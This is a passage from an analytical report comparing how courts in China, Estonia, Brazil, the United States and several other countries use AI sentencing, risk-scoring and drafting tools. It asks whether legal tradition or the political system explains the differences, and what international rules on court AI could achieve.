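However, appeal courts exist partly to make rulings consistent, and judges at both levels have always shared laws, precedents and training. Appeal judges also read the first judgment, so their review is never completely independent of it. Using the same software does no harm if the mistake was in the facts. If the appeal court records that the woman turned herself in, the same program should suggest a shorter sentence. The danger is a mistake in the program itself, such as giving too little weight to a surrender, because entering the correct facts will not reveal it.

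There is little direct evidence on whether appeal courts are less likely to change a sentence when they use the same tool as the first court. No study appears to have compared how often they change sentences with and without a shared tool in any of the four countries. The nearest figures come from Shanghai, where judges accepted proposed sentences more often when prosecutors had used the 206 System. This is consistent with a shared tool making judges more likely to agree, but these were first-instance cases, and possibly easier ones. In the Dane County trial, seeing the PSA's recommendation did not significantly change judges' error rates, which suggests that a reviewer who sees the same score as the first judge will not necessarily follow it.

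Wu and Lin propose that judges form an opinion before they consult the software. This would suit appeal courts well because they hear fewer cases than courts of first instance, so the extra step would take less time overall. If the software records when a judge opens it, a court could also check whether its judges formed their opinion first.

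## Does legal tradition or the political system explain the differences?

An appeal judge in China may see the same suggested sentence that the trial judge saw, whereas an Estonian debtor can stop an automatic order by returning a form. Several things about China could explain such differences. It is the only one of the four countries under one-party rule, but it also has civil law codes, busy judges, a top court that directs all the others and technology companies that work closely with the state. Any of these could matter as much as the Party does.

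### Five explanations and what they predict

Mirjan Damaška's *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986) contrasts "hierarchical" courts, where career officials work in ranks and superiors regularly review their decisions, with "coordinate" courts, where judges of roughly equal standing decide and review is less routine. Continental European courts are mostly hierarchical, and English and American courts are mostly coordinate. If legal tradition determines how courts use software, civil law courts should favor tools that make rulings uniform and should let higher courts supervise those tools. Common law courts should leave the parties to challenge or defend the software's output. A common law country whose senior judges control the tools centrally would be evidence against this explanation.

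If the political system explains the differences, rulers who want control over judges will use software to watch them. Under one-party rule, records of a judge's choices would go to superiors, and explanations of the software would go to officials instead of the parties to a case. In a democracy with independent courts, judges could reject the software's suggestion and answer only to an appeal court. This explanation would be weaker if democracies also made officials justify departures from the software.

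Caseloads, court administration and who supplies the tools may also explain the differences. Under any government, overloaded courts may adopt whatever saves time and check it badly. Rules vary between courts unless a single body runs them all and can impose one set. A company that sells a tool has a commercial reason to hide its formula that a government does not have.

| If the cause is | Oversight | Disclosure | Appeal |
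|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tradition | Higher courts in civil law, the parties in common law | Civil law: reasons in the judgment. Common law: the material each side must answer | Civil law: a full second look. Common law: narrow review, so the contest happens at the hearing |
| Political system | One-party rule: superiors watch judges. Democracy: judges answer only to appeal courts | One-party rule: officials see how the tool works. Democracy: parties do too | One-party rule: appeal judges answer to the same leaders. Democracy: they are independent |
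| Caseload | Busy courts check less | Busy courts explain less | Busy courts make appeals harder |
| Who runs the courts | One body: the same rules everywhere. Several: a patchwork | One body: a national list of tools | One body: a national place to complain |
| Who builds the tools | State: internal checks. Vendor: the vendor's own studies | State: an open formula. Vendor: a trade secret | State: the defence can redo the calculation. Vendor: it needs a court order |

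### The four countries

Legal tradition is a poor predictor of which AI tools a country chooses. China, Estonia and Brazil all have civil law, but Chinese courts use AI to suggest sentences, Estonian courts automate payment orders for uncontested debts, and Brazilian courts use AI to group cases and draft rulings. Brazil bans predictions of reoffending from the reasoning of judgments. Estonia's payment orders are unrelated to making rulings uniform, because nobody examines the claim.

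Legal tradition explains the differences in appeals better than the political system does. A Chinese higher court must review all the facts and the law, while American appeal courts usually ask only whether the judge abused their discretion. Common law courts rely on the parties to find errors. That works for the Public Safety Assessment, because a lawyer can recalculate the score at the hearing. It did not work for Eric Loomis, who could see his COMPAS score but not the formula behind it.

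Chinese judges may have to justify an unusual sentence to the leaders of their own court, and judges in the other three countries have no similar duty. The political explanation is much weaker for disclosure, since none of the four countries yet gives parties a general right to know that a judge drafted a ruling with AI.

Caseload explains much of what courts automate. Brazil's overloaded judges, for example, adopted tools that sort and draft. Brazil also has the most detailed rules of the four countries, so heavy caseloads do not necessarily lead to weak rules. They may contribute to weak enforcement, since the National Council of Justice (CNJ) had evaluated hardly any of the courts' tools by its latest survey.

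Whether a country has national rules depends largely on whether one body can issue them. Brazil's CNJ and China's Supreme People's Court can, but no one in the United States has that power over every court. Central authority does not determine what the rules contain. Both bodies tell judges that they may reject the software's output, but the Chinese court also encourages warnings about rulings that deviate from the norm.

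Most of the risk tools that American state governments use come from private companies, as Nguyen and colleagues note, which supports the explanation about vendors. But a private foundation owns the Public Safety Assessment and publishes its formula, so the important factor is probably whether the owner makes money from the tool. In China it is hard to separate the state from the vendor. Sprick lists Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and a state-owned liquor maker among the investors in ModelBest, which helped build the top court's language model.

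### Risk scores in Spain and England

Spain is a civil law democracy, and its prisons have used risk scores for decades. In 2009, prisons in Catalonia introduced RisCanvi, a tool that a University of Barcelona team worked on at the Catalan government's request. RisCanvi directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to an audit cited by Euronews (2024). It uses 43 facts about a prisoner, such as their education and the age they began offending, to rate their risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Judges deciding on parole typically see the rating in a report on the prisoner.

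Secrecy about risk assessment tools doesn't seem to come only from vendors, since government tools can be secret too. The Catalan justice department runs RisCanvi, but the scoring rule behind such tools is typically hidden from both prisoners and the staff who assess them, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). Spain's police use a state-owned tool for domestic violence cases, VioGén, whose weights were also undisclosed as of August 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Spain* (2025).

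Singh and Castillo propose a remedy that does not require the prisoner to know anything. They trained 78 models that predicted reoffending about equally well, but whose predictions conflicted for about 30% of the people released in 2019. They would give each person the lowest of the 78 scores, which would act as an automatic appeal. The proposal rests on the principle that doubt should favour the accused, and common law countries could adopt it as easily as Spain.

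Spain's Supreme Court has since required more openness than Wisconsin's did in the Loomis case, the opposite of what you would expect from their legal traditions. After seven years of litigation, the Spanish court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who gets help with energy bills. According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the court held that intellectual property does not automatically exempt a public algorithm from disclosure when it affects people's rights. BOSCO is a government program, though, and a court might be more reluctant to make a company disclose its formula.

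An older Spanish tool is similar to China's sentence-deviation warnings. Prison boards use the Risk Factor Table, a formula with ten factors, to help decide whether to grant a prisoner temporary release. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) explains that a board must give special reasons for going against the table. So officials in a democracy can also find it easier to agree with a formula than to depart from it. But a Spanish board gives its reasons to the courts that oversee prisons, and the prisoner's lawyer can read them on appeal, while a judge in Jiangsu gives them to the leaders of the judge's own court.

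Neither legal tradition nor politics explains why Spain wanted these scores. Civio traces the table to the murder of three girls, after which it emerged that one of the perpetrators had escaped during temporary release. It traces RisCanvi to an outcry over the temporary release of convicted rapists. Official accounts of Shanghai's 206 System similarly began with wrongful convictions. Governments often seem to buy such software to avoid repeating a recent mistake that embarrassed them.

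England and Wales, where the common law began, have their own state-run scores. The Offender Assessment System (OASys) dates from 2001, and prison and probation staff use it on more than 1,300 people a day, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation. Such scores are common in British courts and prisons, and the best model is right just under 70% of the time, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026).

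The common law does not seem to make software easier to contest. In England and Wales, prisoners have complained to Statewatch that they could not get false entries behind their OASys scores corrected. Prisoners in Spain face a similar obstacle, because they see only a number from the Risk Factor Table until they appeal to a provincial court. In both places, a prison or probation service produces the score long before a lawyer can question anyone about it.

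England fits the claim about tradition even less well because its judges now supervise their AI tools centrally. In October 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits the judiciary to adopting AI with strict safeguards and robust testing. A steering group under the lead judge must assess each new product or use before it can go ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Judges may use only approved tools, and AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace the judge's assessment of evidence. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that pilot projects tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed.

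The approach in England and Wales is closer to Brazil's system than to the American patchwork, most likely because England and Wales have one judiciary, whose leaders can set policy for all of it. The judiciary's independence matters too. When a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards, the minister answered that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). Estonia is also a democracy, but its justice ministry chose most of the courts' software, so democracy alone does not give judges control over their tools.

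English judges have been slow to tell the parties about their methods. Under their first AI guidance, issued in December 2023, they generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The position in Estonia and Brazil is similar.

The new statement also has a gap in its coverage of risk scores. It covers tools used by judges or on their behalf, but OASys belongs to the prison and probation service, so its scores can probably reach a judge without the steering group's approval. The service is developing a replacement, according to a freedom of information reply published by Statewatch. The replacement will also produce pre-sentence plans, writes Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime. A minister expected parts of it to be used nationally from March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2025).

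### Sentence suggestions in Malaysia and Taiwan

In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began to test software that suggests sentences for drug possession and rape. A company owned by the Sarawak government built it from past cases, and judges may depart from its suggestions. Malaysia has a common law system, so on the traditional view the parties should be able to argue about the suggestion in court. When the courts first used the tool, a defence lawyer objected on constitutional grounds.

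Malaysia therefore supports part of the claim about tradition. Its courts wanted more uniform sentences, which that claim associates with civil law, but a party could contest the software at the hearing. Malaysia's politics are harder to classify. The country holds competitive elections, but the same coalition governed from independence in 1957 until 2018, so Malaysia cannot be used as an example of a common law country under one-party rule.

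Taiwan is the closest comparison with China. Both have civil law codes and a hierarchy of career judges, but Taiwan is a democracy. The Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts, provides software that shows the usual sentences for common offences such as drunk driving, and in 2023 it added a version built with AI. The public can use it too, so a defendant can look up the same range of sentences as the judge. China's top court, by contrast, restricted its full database of judgments to court staff and police.

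Taiwan's software also has no counterpart to the Jiangsu alert, which makes judges explain themselves to court leaders if they depart from the software's number. Judges in both places could still be tempted to follow that number. This comparison is the best evidence for the political explanation, although the two places can differ in many ways besides politics.

Sorting the tools by legal tradition produces no pattern:

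| | Civil law | Common law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Spain | United States, England and Wales |
| Sentence suggestions | China, Taiwan | Malaysia |

### What the comparison can settle

Sprick favors the political explanation, arguing that AI can strengthen the Chinese authorities' political control over judges because they control the training data, direct the research partnerships and test models for ideology. Sprick also thinks that other authoritarian governments will probably watch this approach and that China could export it. The argument fits the top court's language model well but does not explain why Brazil, Estonia and the United States differ from one another.

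Damaška's book suggests how legal tradition and politics could work together. It separates the organisation of judges from the purpose of the state, which may use courts mainly to settle disputes or to carry out policy. China ranks its judges, so an alert can reach a superior, and the Party's policy gives superiors a reason to want it. Taiwan also ranks its judges but does not have that policy. In the United States there would often be no superior to receive an alert, because a trial judge has few superiors apart from the appeal courts.

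On this evidence, the political system mainly explains who monitors judges. Legal tradition explains much of how appeals work and some of how parties contest the software in court. Caseload, court administration and past scdandals do more to explain which tasks courts automate and whether they have national rules on AI.

Four countries are too few to establish firmly whether legal tradition or the political system explains the differences. Even if each of the five explanations had only two possible values, such as civil or common law, they would form 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The four main countries, together with Spain, England, Malaysia and Taiwan, cover at most eight. China has both one-party rule and a top court that directs the other courts, so its alerts alone cannot show which of the two matters more.

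Countries also copy and react to each other, so they are less useful as separate tests of either explanation. Brazil's judicial council turned against risk scores partly because of Loomis. Spain's police stopped using Veripol, software for detecting false robbery reports, in October 2024, shortly after the EU's AI Act classed similar systems as high-risk. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the nineteenth century.

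Comparing tools within one country avoids part of the problem, because the legal tradition and political system stay the same. Two Spanish risk tools lean in opposite directions. Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019. About 545 of them (29%) later returned to prison, and RisCanvi missed roughly 460 (84%) of those who did. It wrongly flagged only about 70 of the others. The Risk Factor Table leans towards refusal. Miguel Clemente, the psychologist who led its design, told Civio that the range of acceptable risk should centre on 50%, but that the prison administration set it at 35% to keep more prisoners inside.

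American courts also respond differently to the same bail score. Their responses depend on local officials' tolerance for risk, so no theory about whole countries will predict them.

### Official descriptions and actual practice

This comparison relies mostly on rules and official descriptions, and judges may behave quite differently. Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. An outside audit had projected its effects by assuming that every court would use it, but *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. A comparison of official documents would still list Pennsylvania among the places where software guides sentencing.

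In Spain, official accounts understate the software's influence. A spokesperson for the prison administration told Civio that the Risk Factor Table is just another tool and does not determine the outcome. Civio's reporters read 250 rulings from 2024 in which provincial courts cited the table, and found that in 206 of them the court based its decision on the table's result. In 37 of those 206, the court overruled the prison board. The reporters searched for rulings that mention the table, so they could not count the decisions that ignored it.

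Officials can also use a risk score to justify a decision they have already made. Ana Gordaliza, a social educator at a Spanish prison, told Civio that boards often use the table to give such decisions a "slightly scientific whitewash". When a board wants to release a foreign prisoner, it leaves out the table and writes about the person's host and good conduct instead. Some American judges treat bail scores in much the same way.

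Official descriptions can therefore exaggerate the influence of software or hide it, and no standard correction will fix both errors. Research on how courts use AI in practice is also uneven: it consists largely of interviews in China, field trials and court data in the United States, and the courts' own surveys in Brazil, with very little on Estonian judges. Chinese judges told Luo about the pressure to conform. Taiwanese judges might describe some of the same pressure if researchers interviewed them as closely, which would reduce the contrast between the two systems.

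The objection barely affects findings about who can see what. COMPAS's weights are secret even if judges rarely look at the score, and a Jiangsu alert reaches court leaders whether or not the judge worries about it. The objection is much more serious for claims about how much software changes rulings. To compare countries on that, researchers would need to know how often judges depart from a suggestion in similar cases, and what happens to those who do. Even these data could miss some of the influence. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, describes the effect of such recommendations on freedom to decide as significant but indirect. A judge who expects the software to propose 24 months may settle on 24 before opening it, and the figures would not show that the software had influenced the ruling.

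## What the comparison means for international rules

Observers abroad can't easily tell whether a judge weighed a case or simply accepted the software's number, so international rules on court AI can realistically cover only what outsiders can check, such as who receives a record or what a court publishes. Such rules spread when states ratify treaties, when suppliers follow the product laws of the markets they sell in, when national bodies copy guidelines, and when officials take ideas home from meetings.

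### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Article 4 requires parties to keep AI consistent with their human rights obligations. Under Article 5 they must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including judicial independence and access to justice. Each state chooses its own measures, so one might ban AI alerts about unusual criminal sentences while another only trains its judges.

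By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Council of Europe says the convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from its own member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

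Fifteen of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed the Council's AI convention, but only five countries outside the Council have: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU's ratification covers Estonia. Brazil and China took no part in the negotiations and can join only once the convention is in force, so the absence of their signatures does not mean they rejected it.

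The Council of Europe's AI convention covers public authorities and the companies that act for them. For other companies, a state may either apply its principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The use of a tool like COMPAS in Eric Loomis's case should count as public use, because a court relied on his score.

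### Product laws and the models underneath

The EU's AI Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU if they sell their systems there or people use the output there. When the EU signed the convention, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the Act "goes global", as Eunews reported. Product laws can affect products sold elsewhere because companies often find it cheaper to build one version for every market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect".

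Trade probably does little to spread rules for court software across borders, because courts build so much of it themselves. A Jiangsu court is not going to sell its sentencing platform to courts in Estonia, and Brazilian courts develop most of their tools without outside partners.

The effect may be stronger for the language models that these tools run on. The Rio de Janeiro court's assistant uses models based on GPT-4, and APOIA uses ChatGPT and Gemini. CEPEJ notes that since 2 August 2025, companies that supply such models in the EU have had to write technical documentation and be open about their training data. A Brazilian auditor can read whatever they publish for Europe, but cannot learn from it how often the model leaves a defendant's argument out of a summary, because that depends on the court's instructions and files.

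A product law can also spread when other countries copy it, as Brazil's pending AI bill shows. Like the EU Act, the version the Senate approved in 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and classes tools that help judges establish facts or apply the law as high-risk. If the lower house passes the bill, foreign companies that sell to Brazilian courts would have to comply. A supplier could then face similar duties in two large markets, the EU and Brazil, which would give it more reason to build a single version for both.

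### Guidelines that become rules

In 2018 CEPEJ adopted a charter on AI in judicial systems with five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and "under user control". CEPEJ says the last principle rules out a prescriptive approach and is meant to keep users informed and in control of their choices.

The European charter is not binding, but it has influenced binding rules in Brazil. The first AI resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), adopted in 2020, cites the charter in its preamble and has a chapter on user control. Brazilian judges can face discipline for breaching a CNJ resolution, so a European recommendation became a duty in Brazil without a treaty.

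UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, has repeated the process worldwide. A consultation draft of its guidelines reports a 2023 survey of judges and other court professionals, in which 44% already used AI tools for work but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training (UNESCO, 2024). The final version, launched in December 2025, contains 15 principles, including human oversight and auditability (Digital Watch, *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*). UNESCO and the University of Oxford have since added a free online course and a checklist for examining AI systems.

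Paraguay's Supreme Court has approved an AI policy that it prepared with UNESCO's office in Montevideo. AI Spectrum India reports that the policy limits AI to a supporting role and requires courts to provide information about its use, particularly where it may affect people's rights. Brazil's far more detailed resolution lets judges decide whether to mention AI in a judgment. A small court system that starts with an international text can therefore end up with a stronger disclosure rule than its larger neighbour, though it is unclear whether Paraguay's judges follow theirs.

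Some European courts already use generative AI in ways that differ from the newest European guidance. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) advise courts to choose generative AI only when simpler solutions do not work, to prefer customised tools under public control, and to run reversible pilots. The guidelines also say the state should remain liable for any damage, so that an injured party would not have to prove whether the judge or the developer was at fault. Of the 33 countries that replied to a survey of Council of Europe states two months earlier, about 15 reported generative AI in their courts, and nearly three-quarters of those mentioned standard products such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

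### Meetings of chief justices and prosecutors

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a security and economic grouping that includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and several Central Asian states. The chief justices of its member states meet regularly, and their 2022 joint statement already mentioned AI. In April 2025 they met in Hangzhou and agreed to promote the "deep integration" of AI and big data into court work, according to Xinhua's *Supreme courts of SCO members to deepen judicial exchanges, cooperation* (2025). The SCO (2025) reported that the heads of delegation also met Chen Wenqing, who leads the Chinese Communist Party's commission for political and legal affairs.

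Individual speakers at the meeting were more cautious. *Officials seek limited use of AI in judiciary* (Cao, 2025) quotes Deng Xiuming of China's Supreme People's Court as promising that "all the final decisions and responsibilities belong to human judges". Shahid Waheed, of Pakistan's Supreme Court, wanted courts to tell litigants when AI had assisted in a decision, which China's national guidance does not clearly require. Mohammad Kazemifard, an Iranian official, proposed a committee to define the limits of AI in judicial decisions and harmonise standards for protecting court data.

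These meetings also give foreign judges a close look at Chinese tools. In the summer of 2026, more than 100 delegates, mostly from SCO countries, attended a forum in Shanghai and reached a consensus on cooperating over AI in court proceedings. They also visited the Shanghai High People's Court, the SCO (2026) reported. That court built the 206 System, which checks evidence and suggests sentences. Visiting judges may learn more from seeing such a system in use than from reading principles.

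China plans to offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years and to build AI cooperation centres for groups including the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to a Xinhua commentary on the Supreme People's Court's website. The commentary is about AI in general, so it is not evidence that China is exporting sentencing software.

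Chief prosecutors from nine BRICS countries, including Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa, adopted their own seven-point declaration (BRICS 2025) in September 2025 at an online meeting hosted by Brazil. The declaration supports laws on AI, training for prosecutors, and accountability for both developers and users. It also says that AI should respect human dignity, avoid bias and be subject to "proper agreed oversight mechanisms", but the signatories did not specify who must agree on these mechanisms. They tied their cooperation to the principle of non-intervention in each other's domestic affairs, so the text gives Brazil's and China's prosecutors no basis for objecting to each other's practices.

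The declaration would also have done little to help the São Paulo man whom prosecutors charged based on a chatbot's report. Less than seven months after Brazil's prosecutors endorsed the declaration, the Superior Court of Justice threw out the report because it lacked minimal reliability. Ordinary evidence law protected the man because the court was willing to apply it against the prosecution.

### The UN Special Rapporteur

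Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, is an independent expert with a mandate from the Human Rights Council, and her reports do not bind states. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Satterthwaite (2025) argues that a tribunal is not independent and impartial unless people can reach a human judge, and that the right to counsel requires a human lawyer.

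Satterthwaite's main contribution is her criticism of the usual safeguard, which is to have a judge check the AI's output. She calls this the "myth of verification". A judge cannot see whether a model learned from discriminatory data, and saves no time by repeating the tool's work to check it. The criticism is strongest for sentencing predictions and weaker for citations, which a court can look up in seconds.

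Several of her recommendations would change practice in the four countries:

| Recommendation | Where it would matter |
|---|---|
| Never use predictive analytics as a basis for detention | American bail hearings with risk scores |
| Judges decide which AI tools courts use | Estonia, where the justice ministry has chosen most of them |
| Nobody has to give up human adjudication because a claim is small | Estonian payment orders |
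| No special exemption from evidence rules for privately owned tools | American criminal trials that rely on secret software |
| Publish key information about court AI so that people can challenge it | China, where official bodies may examine the software's logic |

The ban on predictive analytics is the most contestable. In New Jersey, a risk score leads to a recommendation and a judge makes the decision, so officials could argue that the score is not the "basis" for detention. Taken literally, the ban would also stop courts from using a score to release more people, while judges would still make their own predictions. RAND found that judges who usually followed a bail tool released far more defendants without more reoffending overall.

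Estonia's payment orders probably pass Satterthwaite's test for small claims, because a judge steps in if there is an objection. Satterthwaite reports that many people think using AI to clear Brazil's backlog of more than 80 million cases faster is worth the risk, but insists that courts should first consult widely and consider simpler solutions.

Satterthwaite advises that judges choose the tools, and China could claim to follow this advice because its top court, the Supreme People's Court, is made up of judges. But the court uses that power partly to promote software that supervises lower judges. Satterthwaite also wants to protect the independence of individual judges, and she names China as a country where AI tools monitor judges' decisions and reward conformity. Giving control to the judiciary as a whole will not protect trial judges whose superiors want the software's alerts.

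### The United States at the end of 2026

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but is now moving away from the UN bodies that write guidance for courts. Ratifying the convention would still leave much to the states, whose courts hear most American criminal cases and have adopted the risk scores.

In February 2025 President Trump ended American participation in the Human Rights Council, which created Satterthwaite's mandate. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026, about a year after UNESCO's guidelines for courts appeared. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralize control of AI. The United States is not a member of the SCO or BRICS.

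American courts can still adopt UNESCO principles, since guidelines need no federal signature. The United States also influences foreign courts without treaties. American companies supply the models behind Brazilian drafting tools, and the Loomis case helped turn Brazil against risk scores. The absence of the United States from negotiations matters more for the minimum rules that states could agree on, because the country with the most studied risk scores will not help write them.

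### What it means that a human judge decides

Chinese officials, European guidelines and the Special Rapporteur all insist on a human judge. Brazilian rules make judges responsible for what they sign, and the guidance for American federal courts warns against delegating core judicial work to AI. In Estonia a debtor can always bring a judge in. But a Jiangsu judge who receives a sentence-deviation warning and an American judge who ignores a bail score both meet the requirement that a human judge decide, although they work under very different conditions.

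| Output | Who formally decides | What rejecting it takes | Who learns of the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-deviation warning, Jiangsu | The judge | A justification | The court's leaders |
| Bail score, United States | The judge | Usually a sentence or two at the hearing | The parties and the public |
| Draft judgment, Brazil | The judge | Writing a new text | Usually nobody |
| Payment order, Estonia | Nobody, unless the debtor objects | A form from the debtor | The creditor and the court |

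Deng's version assigns "responsibilities" to human judges, which settles who takes the blame for a wrong ruling. Satterthwaite's version gives the litigant a right to a judge who is free from pressure. A government can fully satisfy Deng's version while violating Satterthwaite's. A judge who alone takes the blame has even more reason to stay close to the predicted sentence, since that is easier to defend.

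The time judges spend explaining why they disagree with the software also adds up. Suppose a judge decides 700 cases a year, disagrees with the software in one case out of ten and spends half an hour on each explanation. That judge would spend 35 hours a year, nearly a working week, on explanations that a colleague who always agrees would not have to give. If the court also counts closed cases in its appraisals, the judge who disagrees would look less productive.

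A UNESCO toolkit that Satterthwaite cites warns that judges may end up justifying why they did not follow the software instead of explaining their decisions. A duty to justify departing from the software does less harm when the reasons go to a court that the affected person can address, as in Spain's prison cases.

An inspector could learn more by asking who receives the record of a judge's disagreements with the AI, and what that person can do to the judge. In the United States, no superior receives an alert when a judge disagrees, but elected judges may still feel pressure to detain, because voters are more likely to hear about a bad release than about a needless detention.

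Software can also choose which judge hears a case. Poland uses a program to assign cases to judges at random, and its authorities have not published the source code. In 2025 a Warsaw court asked the EU Court of Justice about the system, partly out of concern that a single draw had given one judge 56 cases while others received few or none. A human judge would decide each of those cases, but the parties could not check how the program had picked that judge.

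### A minimum standard for every country

A worldwide minimum standard for AI in courts could build on Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Article 14 already guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal, and the committee that monitors the treaty allows no exceptions to this right. Brazil, Estonia and the United States are parties to the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. A new text could spell out what the right requires when a court uses AI.

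The danger is that governments would all agree only to a text that requires no changes. If the standard were that a human judge decides, a court that uses deviation warnings would already comply, and its government could cite the standard as international approval. For example, nine very different governments could accept the phrase "agreed oversight mechanisms" in the BRICS declaration without changing anything.

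Negotiators could avoid this by choosing duties whose breach is easy to see. Disclosure is a good candidate. Waheed proposed it at a meeting in China, Paraguay has adopted a version of it, and CEPEJ wants courts to be open about using AI to draft decisions. Anyone reading a judgment can see whether it names the tool. Checking judgments against a log of the court's own tools would expose missing notices, though secret use of a chatbot would still go undetected.

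None of the four countries yet gives parties a general right to know that AI helped draft a ruling, so a binding disclosure rule might attract few signatures. A guideline would not need signatures. The European charter reached Brazil because the National Council of Justice (CNJ) chose to borrow from it, and a precise sentence about disclosure would be easier to borrow than a principle about human control.

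### Regional standards

Another view is that neighbouring countries with similar courts should write their own rules together. Satterthwaite herself wants AI in courts to respect local languages, cultures and legal traditions. A region can also enforce its rules. Someone in a Council of Europe state who thinks software made a trial unfair can complain to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts, while UNESCO's guidelines offer no such remedy.

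Regional rules would be strongest in the places where people need them least. A case at the European Court of Human Rights does not help a defendant in Jiangsu. If the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) wrote a standard around the "deep integration" of AI, it could make the Chinese approach look like a respectable regional norm. A state can also stop being bound by regional rules. Russia was subject to the European court until 2022, when the Council of Europe expelled it after the invasion of Ukraine, and it now discusses court AI with China in the SCO and BRICS.

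But regions are less closed than this suggests. Uruguay and Japan have signed the European convention, and Brazil borrows from Europe while signing declarations with China. The SCO also includes India and Pakistan, whose judges work in the common law tradition and sometimes rule against their governments. A Pakistani judge's demand for disclosure may carry more weight in Hangzhou than the same demand from Strasbourg. Strict regional rules would still leave out many defendants, but a worldwide agreement that no court enforces might not protect them any better.

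### Technical standards on audits and logs

A more modest proposal would leave human rights to other treaties and set rules only for what courts must record and test. Courts might log the model's version, the documents and instructions it received, its output and the final text. Such a standard could appeal to governments that would never agree on judicial independence, because every court wants to know whether its software works. CEPEJ published a study in 2020 on whether Europe could certify AI tools for courts.

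Common records would also make better audits possible. Suppose that auditors read 300 AI drafts and find no invented precedent. A standard rule of thumb for this situation divides three by the number of cases checked:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

If a court finds no errors in 300 AI drafts, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice decided 525,181 cases in 2025, so a 1% error rate there would affect more than 5,000 cases. If 20 courts used the same model in the same way and each found no errors in 300 drafts, pooling their results would lower the limit to 3 ÷ 6,000 = 0.05%, or about 260 cases in a court of that size. Pooling works only if the courts log the same things, and it works less well across countries because laws and languages differ.

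But a good log also helps supervisors monitor judges. It would let an appeal judge see what a colleague changed in a draft, and let a court president list every judge who rejected the sentence the software recommended. Shanghai's courts already want warnings throughout a case, and an international logging standard could help them collect cleaner data on their own judges. The standard's effect would depend on the country, even if supporters call it neutral.

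Designers could reduce the danger by separating the records. The parties and the appeal court would see the log of their own case, while administrators would see only totals showing how often the tool is wrong. A small court would have to pool its figures with others, because everyone could guess which of its three criminal judges departs from the tool most often. Barring court presidents from reading a named judge's log is a matter of judicial independence as well as engineering, and the governments that most want to read such logs are the least likely to accept the restriction. Without it, Estonia and Brazil would still gain a way to test their tools, but judges in Jiangsu might be better off if their courts kept poorer records.
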